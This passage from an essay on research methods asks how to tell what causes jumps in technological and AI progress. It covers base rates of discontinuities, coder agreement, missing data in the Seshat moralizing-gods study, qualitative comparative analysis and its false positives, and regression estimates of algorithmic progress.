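| Everything else | 8 | 1 | 5 |

One plausible reason for the difference is that a determined builder can improve one feature by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* was enormous, but apparently never filled its holds. But the count of 73 exaggerates the contrast because some trends overlap. The Eiffel Tower, for instance, appears as a jump in three trends for the height of structures. The share of trends with a jump is a better measure, though overlap distorts it too.

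The investigation also found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The method probably produces some of this overlap, since the first point on a steeper slope already lies above the old trend.

These patterns don't show what causes jumps, because the researchers noted "anything interesting" about each jump's circumstances after finding it, rather than filling in a fixed list for every trend. For nuclear weapons, they noted newly discovered physics and a huge increase in spending. Particle accelerators also combined new physics with large budgets, yet none of the three measures of their performance jumped by ten years of progress. To test whether spending causes jumps, someone would have to code it for all 38 trends, including those without jumps.

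Even a cause that seems obvious can be wrong. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not cross the Atlantic non-stop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When one did in 1919, the record for crossing speed jumped because it reflected years of gradual improvement all at once. A coder who attributed that jump to a breakthrough in aircraft speed would be wrong.

### How common are jumps?

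Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as at most a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are, because it went looking for them. For example, if people were ten times as likely to suggest a trend that had jumped as one that hadn't, a true rate of 4.4% would produce a sample in which 32% had jumped. AI Impacts also examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction.

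The same jumps can also seem rare or common depending on how they are measured. They occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate "extremely low", while citing an earlier count of around five verified jumps, each equal to more than ten years of progress.

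In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, rather than picking them for their jumps. Relying mostly on their Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24%. With only 50 technologies, the margin from chance alone is roughly 14% to 37%. Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which would lower the rate to 8%.

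His list is a better starting point for a base rate, though Wikipedia's editors favour technologies that succeeded. His coding is looser. For aviation, he recorded a big jump on the grounds that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". This entry mixes the outcome with a supposed cause, so it can't be used to test whether capable inventors cause jumps. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated, he marked seven as plausibly big jumps and one as a possible medium-sized jump, whereas AI Impacts had found jumps in only three.

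Some of this disagreement comes from the rules rather than carelessness. Sempere counts printing as a jump. AI Impacts found no robust jump in the number or price of books, but found that the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43 soon after the printing press. That is a slope change in the terms used here, and a rule designed to catch single large steps can easily miss it.

### Did AI wait for data?

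In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, the scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross used six famous advances in AI to make a claim about what drives such advances. For each one, he worked out how much earlier its main algorithm and main dataset had become available.

| Advance | Years since the algorithm | Years since the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (1994) | 10 | 3 |
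| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess (1997) | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation (2005) | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) | 20 | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects (2014) | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's software plays Atari games (2015) | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

He suggested that datasets, not algorithms, may have been holding AI back.

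The averages depend on how he chose the dates. He dated algorithms from the first publication of an ancestor, but dated Watson's documents from their latest update. GoogLeNet's own network design appeared in 2014, DeepMind first described its Atari method in 2013, and Wikipedia, one of Watson's main sources, began in 2001. With these three dates, the average is 10.5 years for algorithms and 4.2 years for datasets, and the ratio between them falls from nearly 7 to 2.5. Either set of dates is defensible, so researchers have to set the rule for choosing dates before they collect them.

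Two of the datasets, ImageNet and the collection of Atari games, were also the tests, so nobody could approach human performance on them before they existed, however good their algorithm was. Wissner-Gross also left out computing hardware. Deep Blue ran on chess chips that IBM had designed for it, and by his reasoning these might have been the limiting factor.

All six of his cases are successes, and how much they prove depends on how common new datasets were across AI research, which he doesn't report. Suppose that at any time 95% of the tasks researchers worked on had received a new dataset within the previous six years. Even if data made no difference, the probability that all six successes would follow new data would be 0.95⁶, or 74%. If only 30% of tasks had received one, the probability would be 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400, and the pattern would be striking. To find out which figure is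 closer, one would have to list the datasets that led nowhere and the tasks that advanced without a new one.

The average wait of 18 years also leaves out algorithms that never led to an advance, because they have no wait to measure. Old algorithms remain in the literature, while larger datasets keep replacing smaller ones, so a typical advance would combine an old algorithm with recent data regardless of what caused it.

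Jack Morris, an AI researcher, later made a stronger claim. In Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, he matches four breakthroughs behind today's language models with four sources of data:

- AlexNet with ImageNet's labelled images
- the Transformer with text from the web
- learning from human feedback with people's ratings of a model's answers
- reasoning models with "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer

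Morris dates each data source from its first use at scale, so the source always appears at the same time as the breakthrough. Wissner-Gross dated most of his from when they became available. By that rule, compilers came some seventy years before reasoning models, while Morris traces the reinforcement learning behind those models to 1992. The data source was therefore older than the method, and by Wissner-Gross's argument the method would be the bottleneck. Morris himself writes that the Transformer "unlocked" training on the web, which suggests that method and data were both necessary.

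Morris gives one reason to think that particular methods matter little. Researchers spent about a year adjusting a different kind of network until it performed about as well as a Transformer trained on the same data. That supports his view that something else would have served if the Transformer had not been invented, but a substitute that took longer to find, or needed more computing power, would still have delayed the breakthrough. Morris also mentions two huge models, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, that improved only marginally on their predecessors. They are useful evidence for his argument because they show what a larger model achieved without a new source of data. He gives no similar examples of new data sources that disappointed.

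### Measuring agreement between coders

AI Impacts relied on one researcher's judgement of robustness, and Sempere, Wissner-Gross and Morris each coded alone. With two coders, it becomes possible to see how far the codes depend on the person. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two coders with what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder used each code as many times as before but assigned the codes to cases at random.

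Suppose two people read accounts of 20 jumps and decide whether growth in compute preceded each one. Each answers yes for 14 jumps, and their answers match for 16.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 2 |
| First coder: no | 2 | 4 |

The coders agreed on 80% of cases. By chance, both would say yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the coders achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

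The coders also disagreed about which cases lacked compute growth, and those cases are the ones that would show whether jumps can happen without it. At least one coder answered no in eight cases, but both did in only four. If each coder had answered yes in 18 of the 20 cases and they had still agreed on 16, kappa would be slightly below zero. When nearly every case has the supposed cause, even high raw agreement is little evidence that the coders can recognise its absence.

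A low kappa usually means the rule is vague. The coders can discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule and code a fresh batch. They can also keep the original answers so that others can test whether the conclusion depends on them. A high kappa doesn't make the codes correct, since two coders who read the same mistaken history will make the same mistake.

### When no record becomes a "no"

Studies of upheaval often go back centuries, and records for much of that time are missing. An ancient state with no recorded revolts may have been peaceful, or it may have lost its records. The best-known warning about such gaps comes from a study of religion.

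In *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) used Seshat, a databank of coded historical records, to test whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies to form. The study covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, according to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*. Whitehouse and his co-authors concluded that such gods appeared only after societies had grown to around a million people, so belief in them could not have caused the growth.

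*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the original paper's data and code. Of 801 observations about these gods, Seshat listed 490, or 61%, as unknown or suspected unknown. The original paper changed all 490 to "absent" without reporting it. In the 12 regions used for the main test, only one observation from before the gods' first appearance was a known absence.

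The gaps were systematic. Many came from small societies without writing, and moralizing gods usually entered the data at the same time as writing or soon after it. In the data for Hawaii, these gods first appear when Europeans wrote the beliefs down, although historical reconstructions suggest that Hawaiians held such beliefs well before then.

This made the conclusion fragile. The original test compared how fast societies grew more complex in the seven centuries before and after the gods first appeared. It found slower growth afterwards, with a t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of −4.87. When Beheim and his co-authors dated each first appearance a century earlier, the t-statistic became +3.44, meaning growth was faster afterwards. They also tried leaving out six regions where the gods had arrived with conquerors or missionaries. In the remaining six, the original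 difference was no longer statistically significant, and dating the first appearances 300 years earlier reversed it.

These reanalyses undermine the original claim more than they establish the opposite one. The critics report a correlation of 0.97 between missing data and "absent" codes, which implies only about a dozen known absences among the 801 observations. Moralizing gods were present in about 37% of observations if every unknown was really an absence, and in about 98% if every unknown was really a presence. Leaving out the unknowns isn't neutral either, because almost all the remaining observations are presences.

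Historians found problems in the known values as well. Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues, in *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, checked the religious codes for 12 early Chinese states against a database that relies on experts, and fewer than a third matched. They found that a single research assistant had usually done the coding, with no measure of agreement between coders. For one region of China, 16 of the 110 data points were separate observations, and the rest were copied from one period to another. The one known absence in the main test also came from this region, and it was based on a scholar whose view two other specialists contradict. Slingerland and several co-authors work on the database they used for comparison, so they have an interest in the result. Whitehouse, in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born*, replied that the critics had misunderstood or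 misrepresented Seshat's methods and that their criticisms did not affect the main findings.

The Seshat team at first defended the paper's result. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods* argued that Beheim and his co-authors had mishandled cases in which these beliefs spread from societies that were already complex. But in 2021 Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper. In the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reproduces, they accepted that they should have coded some periods as "absent" or "inferred absent" from the start, instead of converting unknowns during the analysis. They said their revised data still strongly supported the original conclusions, but the changes were large enough to require a retraction.

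An "inferred absent" code can be legitimate. If detailed accounts of a society's religion never mention punishing gods, that is evidence that the society didn't believe in them, but a lack of accounts is not. The coder should decide which case applies to each society and record the reason, so that others can rerun the analysis without the inferred codes.

The corrected study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that its main findings did not change significantly. In *Big Gods and Big Science*, a later response to critics, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues name warfare and productive farming as major drivers of both complex societies and moralizing religion. If they are right, warfare and farming are confounders, and the order in which gods and large societies appeared is weaker evidence about cause than either side had hoped. Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner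 (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, criticise every step of the follow-up work, from producing the data to modelling it, and consider the question unresolved. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the original conclusion than to the authors' failure to disclose how much data was missing.

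## Comparing cases with truth tables

Once researchers have coded a set of cases, they can compare the cases that had a jump or an upheaval with those that didn't. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the classic rules for this in *A System of Logic* (1843). In his method of agreement, researchers take several cases with the same outcome and look for the one circumstance they share. In his method of difference, they take one case with the outcome and one without it, alike in every circumstance but one, and conclude that this circumstance is the cause or a necessary part of the cause.

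Suppose that one jump in AI followed growth in compute and a new dataset, while another followed growth in compute and a new training method. A researcher using the method of agreement would conclude that compute caused both. That conclusion is wrong if the dataset caused one jump and the training method the other, so the method works only if an outcome has a single cause. The method of difference doesn't need that assumption. If two laboratories are alike except that one has a new dataset, and only that one makes a jump, then the dataset mattered there. But it may have mattered only because both had plenty of compute, so the result may not hold for a laboratory with less. Both methods also assume that the researcher has listed the true cause and coded every case correctly, and that chance plays no part in the outcome.

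Mill himself thought his methods would fail for whole societies. To learn whether tariffs enrich a country, one would need two countries alike in everything except their trade policy, and he doubted such a pair could exist.

### Revolutions in France, Russia and China

The sociologist Theda Skocpol nevertheless used both methods in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). The French, Russian and Chinese revolutions differed in many ways, but according to Skocpol, in all three the state broke down under pressure from more advanced rivals abroad, and peasants had enough local organisation to revolt. She also looked at cases with only one of these features. In England in the 1640s the monarchy fell without a peasant revolt, and in Russia in 1905 peasants revolted but the state survived. Neither led to a social revolution, by which she meant a rapid transformation of both the state and the class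 structure.

This argument depends heavily on the contrasts with England and with Russia in 1905, because three cases can easily share a feature by chance. If half of all states have some feature, the probability that three unrelated states all have it is 1 in 8. A historian who considers ten such features should expect all three states to share one or two of them.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) that Skocpol had not properly tested the role of foreign pressure, since many countries came under pressure and had no revolution. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that, in her judgement, met Skocpol's other conditions. She counted a lost war as serious pressure if it brought invasion or loss of territory, and checked whether a revolution followed within 20 years. Most of these defeats led to no revolution, and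 the revolutions in Mexico (1910) and Nicaragua (1979) did not follow such a defeat. Only Bolivia, which fought the Chaco War until 1935 and had a revolution in 1952, fitted Skocpol's claim.

David Collier and James Mahoney replied in 1996 that Skocpol had limited her theory to ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, which excludes Latin America. The reply is fair, because Skocpol had set that limit a decade before Geddes's test. But the limit leaves very few states on which to test the theory.

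Another reply is that if Skocpol meant that state breakdown is necessary for a social revolution, then revolutions are the right cases to study, as the political scientist Douglas Dion pointed out in 1998. Suppose that breakdown is present either in every revolution or in only half of them, and that the two seem equally likely at first. Each revolution with a breakdown then doubles the odds that breakdown is necessary, so three such revolutions raise the probability to 89% and five raise it to 97%. The evidence would be far weaker if the alternative were that 95% of revolutions involve a breakdown, because three cases would then multiply the odds by only 1.17. This reply also doesn't answer all of Geddes's evidence. Defeats without revolutions don't contradict a claim that foreign pressure is necessary, but Mexico and Nicaragua do if the theory applies to them and defeat is a good measure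 of pressure.

### From codes to a formula

Mill's methods are designed to find a single circumstance, but Skocpol's theory is about a combination of circumstances. The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to study outcomes that depend on combinations of conditions or have more than one cause.

The researcher first calibrates the conditions, which means setting rules that turn measurements into codes. In the invented example below, the compute condition counts as present if compute grew at least tenfold in the previous three years.

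| Invented case | Growth in compute | Compute | New data | New method | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40× | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 12× | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | 25× | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 3× | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 30× | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | 4× | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | 2× | No | No | No | No |
| 8 | 6× | No | No | No | No |

Next comes the truth table, which has one row for every possible combination of conditions. Three conditions give 2³, or eight, rows.

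| Compute | New data | New method | Cases | Cases with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2, 3 | 2 of 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 5 | 0 of 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 6 | 0 of 1 |
| No | No | No | 7, 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Unknown |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | Unknown |

The researcher then calculates two numbers:

consistency = cases with both the combination and the outcome / cases with the combination

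coverage = cases with both the combination and the outcome / cases with the outcome

Compute alone has a consistency of 3/4, because case 5 had compute and no jump. Compute together with new data has a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 3/4. The researcher counts a row as leading to a jump if it meets a chosen minimum number of cases and minimum consistency, here one case and 0.8.

The last step reduces these rows to a formula. The top two rows differ only in whether there was a new method, so the method makes no difference there and drops out. This leaves "compute and new data, or a new method without either". If the researcher assumes that the two empty rows would also have led to jumps, the formula shortens to "compute and new data, or a new method". This version is easier to remember, but it depends on a guess about combinations that nobody has observed. Researchers call the first formula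 the complex solution and the second the parsimonious solution. An intermediate solution fills in only the empty rows whose outcome theory predicts.

A small change in calibration can change the formula. If fourfold growth in compute were enough to count, case 6 would move to the row with compute and new data but no new method. Only two of the three cases in that row would then have jumped. The row's consistency would be 0.67, so it would fail. The parsimonious solution would become just "a new method", without compute or data.

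Fuzzy-set QCA replaces yes and no with scores between 0 and 1. A case's score for a combination of conditions is its lowest score on any of them. If X is this score and Y is the score for the outcome, consistency is the sum of the smaller of X and Y in each case, divided by the sum of X. For three cases with X scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and Y scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7, this is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 1.7, or 0.88. Rutten (2025), in *Making degreeness count in QCA*, points out that the finer scores play no role in reducing the truth table, which still treats each row as either in or out.

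An ordinary truth table also doesn't record the order of events. A researcher can add a condition such as "the data came before the compute", but it can't be judged true or false in cases where either is missing. The textbook chapter *QCA extensions* gives a 17-case example in which 11 cases have a dash in the column for order, so only six provide information about it.

QCA relaxes Mill's assumption of a single cause but keeps others. Hug, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013), accepts QCA for testing claims that allow no exceptions, using data without errors, but argues that few fields have theories that meet this standard. The political scientist Jason Seawright argues that QCA assumes that association amounts to causation, and concludes that its assumptions are at least as restrictive as those of regression.

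### How easily chance fits

The formula in the invented example fits all eight cases. To judge how impressive that is, suppose a researcher has eight cases, four of them jumps, and codes ten conditions for each by flipping a coin. How many formulas would fit perfectly?

Each of the ten conditions can be present or absent, so there are 20 formulas with a single condition. Each formula has a (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 256, probability of matching all eight outcomes, so the expected number of matches is 20/256, or about 0.08.

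Ten conditions form 45 pairs. A formula joins the two conditions in a pair with "and" or "or", and each condition can be either present or absent. This gives eight formulas per pair, or 360 in total. An "and" formula is true of a random case with probability 1/4. To fit, it must be true of all four jumps and false of the other four cases, which has probability (1/4)⁴ × (3/4)⁴, or about 0.0012. An "or" formula is true with probability 3/4, so it has the same probability of fitting. The expected number of matches is therefore 360 × 0.0012, or about 0.44.

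Together, that makes about 0.5 perfect formulas on average from data with no pattern. The probability of finding at least one is lower than 0.5 because fits tend to cluster. If they were independent, it would be about 40%.

This calculation assumes that the cases and the conditions are independent, that each condition is present half the time, and that the researcher tries only formulas with at most two conditions. Adding every formula that uses three conditions once each, such as "compute, and either data or a new method", raises the expected number of perfect fits to about 18. The expected number also rises when jumps are rare, because an "and" formula is false of most cases. If only two of the eight cases were jumps, the researcher could expect about two perfect fits from formulas with at most two conditions.

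### QCA on random data

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson made this objection to QCA and proposed shuffling the data to see whether the method still produced a formula. Defenders answered that QCA's safeguards, such as a high minimum consistency and a minimum number of cases per row, would filter out random patterns.

Gibson and Vann (2018), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, ran QCA on about 2.5 million random datasets of 10 to 60 cases, and their results partly support the defence. Raising the minimum number of cases per row by one roughly halved the odds of getting a formula. Raising the minimum consistency worked well only when the outcome was rare. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 cut the predicted chance of a spurious formula from about 50% to 20% when a tenth of cases had the outcome, but a stricter minimum didn't help when nine tenths had it.

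Gibson and Vann then studied rallies by the Tea Party, a conservative American protest movement, in Florida's 67 counties, 19 of which had at least one. With five conditions and minimums of 0.85 for consistency and one case per row, QCA gave three combinations of conditions, each with perfect consistency. To check these results, they generated 2,000 random datasets with the same number of cases and the same share of cases meeting each condition. QCA found a formula in 94% of the random datasets.

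Requiring three cases per row and a consistency of 0.9 left one combination. It described non-Republican counties with many graduates, a large Black population, low unemployment and few evangelicals, and covered six of the 19 counties with rallies. At these settings, 6% of random datasets still gave a formula.

This test may be too harsh on the surviving combination, because it measures how often random data give any formula at all, rather than one as good as this. The probability that six random counties all had rallies is (19/67)⁶, or about 1 in 1,900. At most 11 rows of the truth table could contain six counties each, so the chance that random data would produce such a row is below 1%. However, Gibson and Vann tightened the settings after seeing the data, and neighbouring counties are hardly independent.

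In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2015) proposed a test that accounts for the strength of the result. It keeps each case's conditions fixed, shuffles the outcomes among the cases thousands of times and recalculates the consistency each time. The more combinations the researcher tried, the stricter the threshold for significance.

The documentation for his software, *fsQCApermTest*, applies the test to an example close to Skocpol's theory. The data, which *R/social.revolutions.R* describes as hypothetical, score 20 cases on state breakdown, popular insurrection and social revolution. Breakdown with insurrection has a consistency of 1, above the range of 0.62 to 0.86 for shuffled outcomes, so chance is a poor explanation. Insurrection without breakdown has a consistency of 0.67, within its range of 0.54 to 0.82. Both ranges extend above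 0.8, so a researcher who accepted any consistency above that level could mistake a chance result for a causal one.

Braumoeller also re-examined a study of why some protests succeeded in the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010. He concluded that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance. His dataset covers 20 states and nine conditions, from inequality to internet use, according to RDocumentation's *Arab.Spring*. Nine conditions allow 512 combinations, so at least 492 rows of a full truth table would be empty.

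A smaller list of conditions reduces this problem but may introduce another. Espino compares 11 large protest movements between 2010 and 2014 in *Beyond Structural Explanations*. He finds that military insubordination, a divided elite and a lack of foreign support were each necessary for the regime to collapse, and together sufficient. With only three conditions, a perfect fit is less likely to be a coincidence. But an army that disobeys its government is already part of the collapse, so the formula may describe how regimes fall better than it explains why. The protests also inspired one another, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent cases would.

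*Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground* (Krogslund, Choi and Poertner, 2015) examined how much published results depend on the researcher's settings. It reanalysed three studies thousands of times with different settings, then added a condition made of random numbers.

| Study | Share of results in which the random condition entered the formula |
|---|---|
| Welfare spending in South Korea | 75% |
| Trade reform in Latin America | 99% |
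| Support for a common EU foreign policy | 100% |

These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful researcher. Krogslund and his co-authors drew the consistency thresholds at random between 0 and 1, so many of their runs used much lower thresholds than the 0.75 and 0.85 in two of the original studies. A random condition can also appear alongside a real one in a formula without making the real one false.

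But small changes near the usual settings mattered too. In the study of trade reform, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.77 added weak economic growth to the combination that was supposed to produce rapid reform. In the Korean study, moving the cut-off between "high" and "low" by up to 2.5% more than doubled the number of different formulas that QCA could produce. The same change made little difference to the Latin American results as long as the minimum consistency was above 0.5.

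Defenders have found faults in some of the critics' work. The political scientist Ingo Rohlfing notes that a well-known critique by Samuel Lucas and Alisa Szatrowski had a mistake in its first simulation. An earlier study by Svend-Erik Skaaning found QCA results fairly stable, though Krogslund and colleagues object that he tried only a few widely spaced settings.

Defenders also stress that QCA users are supposed to go back to their cases and revise the conditions based on what they find. This can expose a formula that makes no sense, but it can also make false positives more likely, because someone who redefines conditions until the contradictions disappear has tried many more formulas than appear in the final paper. A shuffling test would have to repeat those revisions on every shuffled dataset, which is hard if they depended on judgement.

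*ThS-QCA* (Toyoda, 2026) presents software that makes it easier to show how much results depend on the chosen thresholds. It repeats the analysis across a grid of thresholds for the conditions, the outcome or both. Toyoda expects that as the outcome threshold rises, fewer combinations of conditions will suffice and each will need more conditions. A researcher studying AI could check whether the formula for jumps of one year of progress still holds for jumps of three years. Toyoda doesn't offer this as a test of robustness, and it doesn't protect against chance results, which become more likely if a researcher tries a hundred settings and reports only the neatest formula.

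### How many cases would AI need?

Nobody appears to have published a QCA of jumps in AI capability. The coin-flip calculation gives a rough idea of how many cases such a study would need. The table below again assumes ten random conditions and jumps in half the cases.

| Independent cases | Expected perfect fits with up to two conditions | Expected perfect fits with up to three conditions |
|---|---|---|
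| 8 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

To rule out luck, a researcher would therefore need at least about 12 independent cases for formulas with two conditions, and 16 to 18 for formulas with three. If the researcher accepted formulas that get one case wrong, as seems reasonable when codes contain errors, the three-condition search would need about 22. Meeting these minimums wouldn't rule out a confounder, and a researcher who considered more than ten conditions would need more cases.

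The existing collections fall well short of what QCA needs. Epoch AI's index shows only one speed-up, and the ten events behind AI Impacts' largest robust jumps come from outside AI and are not all independent. The six AI advances that Wissner-Gross lists are all successes, so every row of their truth table would have a consistency of 1 and QCA could not rule out any condition.

A researcher could get more cases by counting each benchmark or task separately, but a single new model often raises scores on many benchmarks at once, so the cases would not be independent. By the earlier formula for correlated episodes, 171 cases with a correlation of 0.05 carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, even thousands of benchmarks would carry less information than ten independent cases.

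## Dividing progress among compute, algorithms and data by regression

AI has had too few jumps for a truth table, but it has produced many models. Researchers studying what drives progress therefore often collect hundreds of models, record each one's training compute, data, release date and performance, and fit a regression. This changes the question, because the cases are now models instead of jumps. The regression estimates how much performance usually improves when compute grows tenfold, or when a year passes and compute stays the same. Researchers can then combine these rates with how fast each driver grew to calculate how much it contributed to progress over a given period.

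The number of models overstates the amount of evidence. Many entries on public leaderboards are variants of an existing "base" model that has been given extra training. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found training-data figures for 770 leaderboard entries, but those entries are built on only 211 base models. If variants of the same base have a correlation of 0.8, applying the earlier formula within each group shows that the 770 entries are worth about 250 independent ones. The base models aren't independent either, since they come from the same few years and from laboratories that copy one another and train on much of the same text.

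### Calendar time as a stand-in for algorithms

The most widely repeated estimate says that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, based it on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their loss on three standard collections of text. Nobody has a direct measure of how good an algorithm is, so they let calendar time stand in for it:

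loss = A / (N·eⁿᵗ)ᵅ + B / (D·eᵈᵗ)ᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data and t is time in years. As algorithms improve, a model performs as if it had more parameters and data than it has, and these gains grow at yearly rates n and d, respectively. A, B, α and β are further values to estimate.

The published estimates imply that n is about 0.06 and d about 0.9. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at n + d, or 0.96, which is a factor of e⁰·⁹⁶, or 2.6, each year. This is close to the headline result that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain per year. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's newsletter reports a later calculation with updated data that widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

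The equation estimates the sum of the parameter bonus and the data bonus more precisely than either bonus alone, because when one estimate is too high the other tends to be too low. Neither bonus differs significantly from zero on its own. The equation also can't distinguish between an algorithm that learns more from each token and a dataset with better tokens. "Algorithmic progress" here means everything that improved with time except the amounts of compute and data.

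To limit near-duplicates, Ho and colleagues used at most three models from any one paper. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The equation has a more basic limit for testing what causes jumps, because it makes algorithms improve smoothly and at the same rate for everyone, so no single invention can produce a step. In a variant, Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the Transformer and estimated its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to match older designs. They estimated a gain of 7.2, or about two years of progress at their yearly rate, but the interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7. They also let the rate of progress change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to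 2020, and only the 2017 cut-off showed a pronounced difference. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warned that their method could easily miss a smaller one.

Compounding their yearly rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this attributes 58% of the growth in "effective compute" to physical compute and 42% to algorithms. But the 22,000-fold gain is an extrapolation, and they observed no efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

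### Laboratories choose their compute after seeing their algorithms

Two laboratories that release a model on the same day have equally good algorithms, according to the equation. They obviously may not, and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could distort the estimated rate. To keep the algebra short, he considered only the data term. In logarithms, the true relationship is then

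ln(loss) = constant − β·ln D − β·p·t − β·q

Here p is the true yearly rate of progress, and q is how far a laboratory's algorithms are above or below the average for their date. The researcher cannot observe q and leaves it out.

Leaving it out would do no harm if q were unrelated to D. But laboratories test their methods on small training runs before they decide how big to make the large one, so D probably depends on q. Suppose that average data grows at a rate g, and that laboratories using more data than the trend also tend to have better algorithms, with q equal on average to s·(ln D − g·t). Putting this into the equation changes the coefficient on ln D from β to β(1 + s), and the coefficient on time from β·p to β(p − s·g). The researcher divides the second by the first and gets

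estimated rate = (p − s·g) / (1 + s)

If s is positive, the regression attributes gains from better algorithms to data, so it underestimates how fast algorithms improved. It overestimates that rate if s is negative.

Whitfill simulated this using the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues, with the true rate set to 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. Setting g to 0.95 and s to plus or minus 0.25 in the formula gives nearly the same estimates. He cautions that the size of the error depends on how much he assumed quality varies between laboratories.

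The sign is hard to guess. Companies that are good at gathering data are often good at designing algorithms too, which would make it positive. But a company with much better algorithms may lead the field with a modest dataset and have no reason to collect more, which would make it negative.

Whitfill offers one clue that it is negative. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, but 0.04 in the regression by Ho and colleagues. Since β is in the denominator, the regression might overstate the rate of progress about ninefold. If so, a yearly gain of 2.5-fold in data efficiency would shrink to about 10%. Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper.

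The bias is a serious possibility, but Whitfill himself stresses that the factor of nine rests on a shaky comparison. Ho and colleagues point to earlier experiments, also with a fixed type of model, in which loss fell with compute at an exponent of about 0.05. This is almost exactly what their own estimates imply, so comparing the regression with those experiments shows little sign of bias. Ho and colleagues suspect that the later experiments gave a higher figure because they covered a different range of model sizes.

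One remedy is to assign compute or algorithms at random, which requires new training runs. Another is to find an instrument, something that changes how much compute a laboratory uses but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of its algorithms. A fire at a chip factory might work if it delayed only some laboratories' orders.

### "Secret sauce" in 809 models

A partial remedy is to give each laboratory its own term in the equation. Mertens and colleagues did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

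ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b·log₁₀C + period + developer + e

Here y is a model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The period term captures the progress all developers share in each of three periods of roughly a year. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, or "secret sauce". The error e captures whatever is specific to one model.

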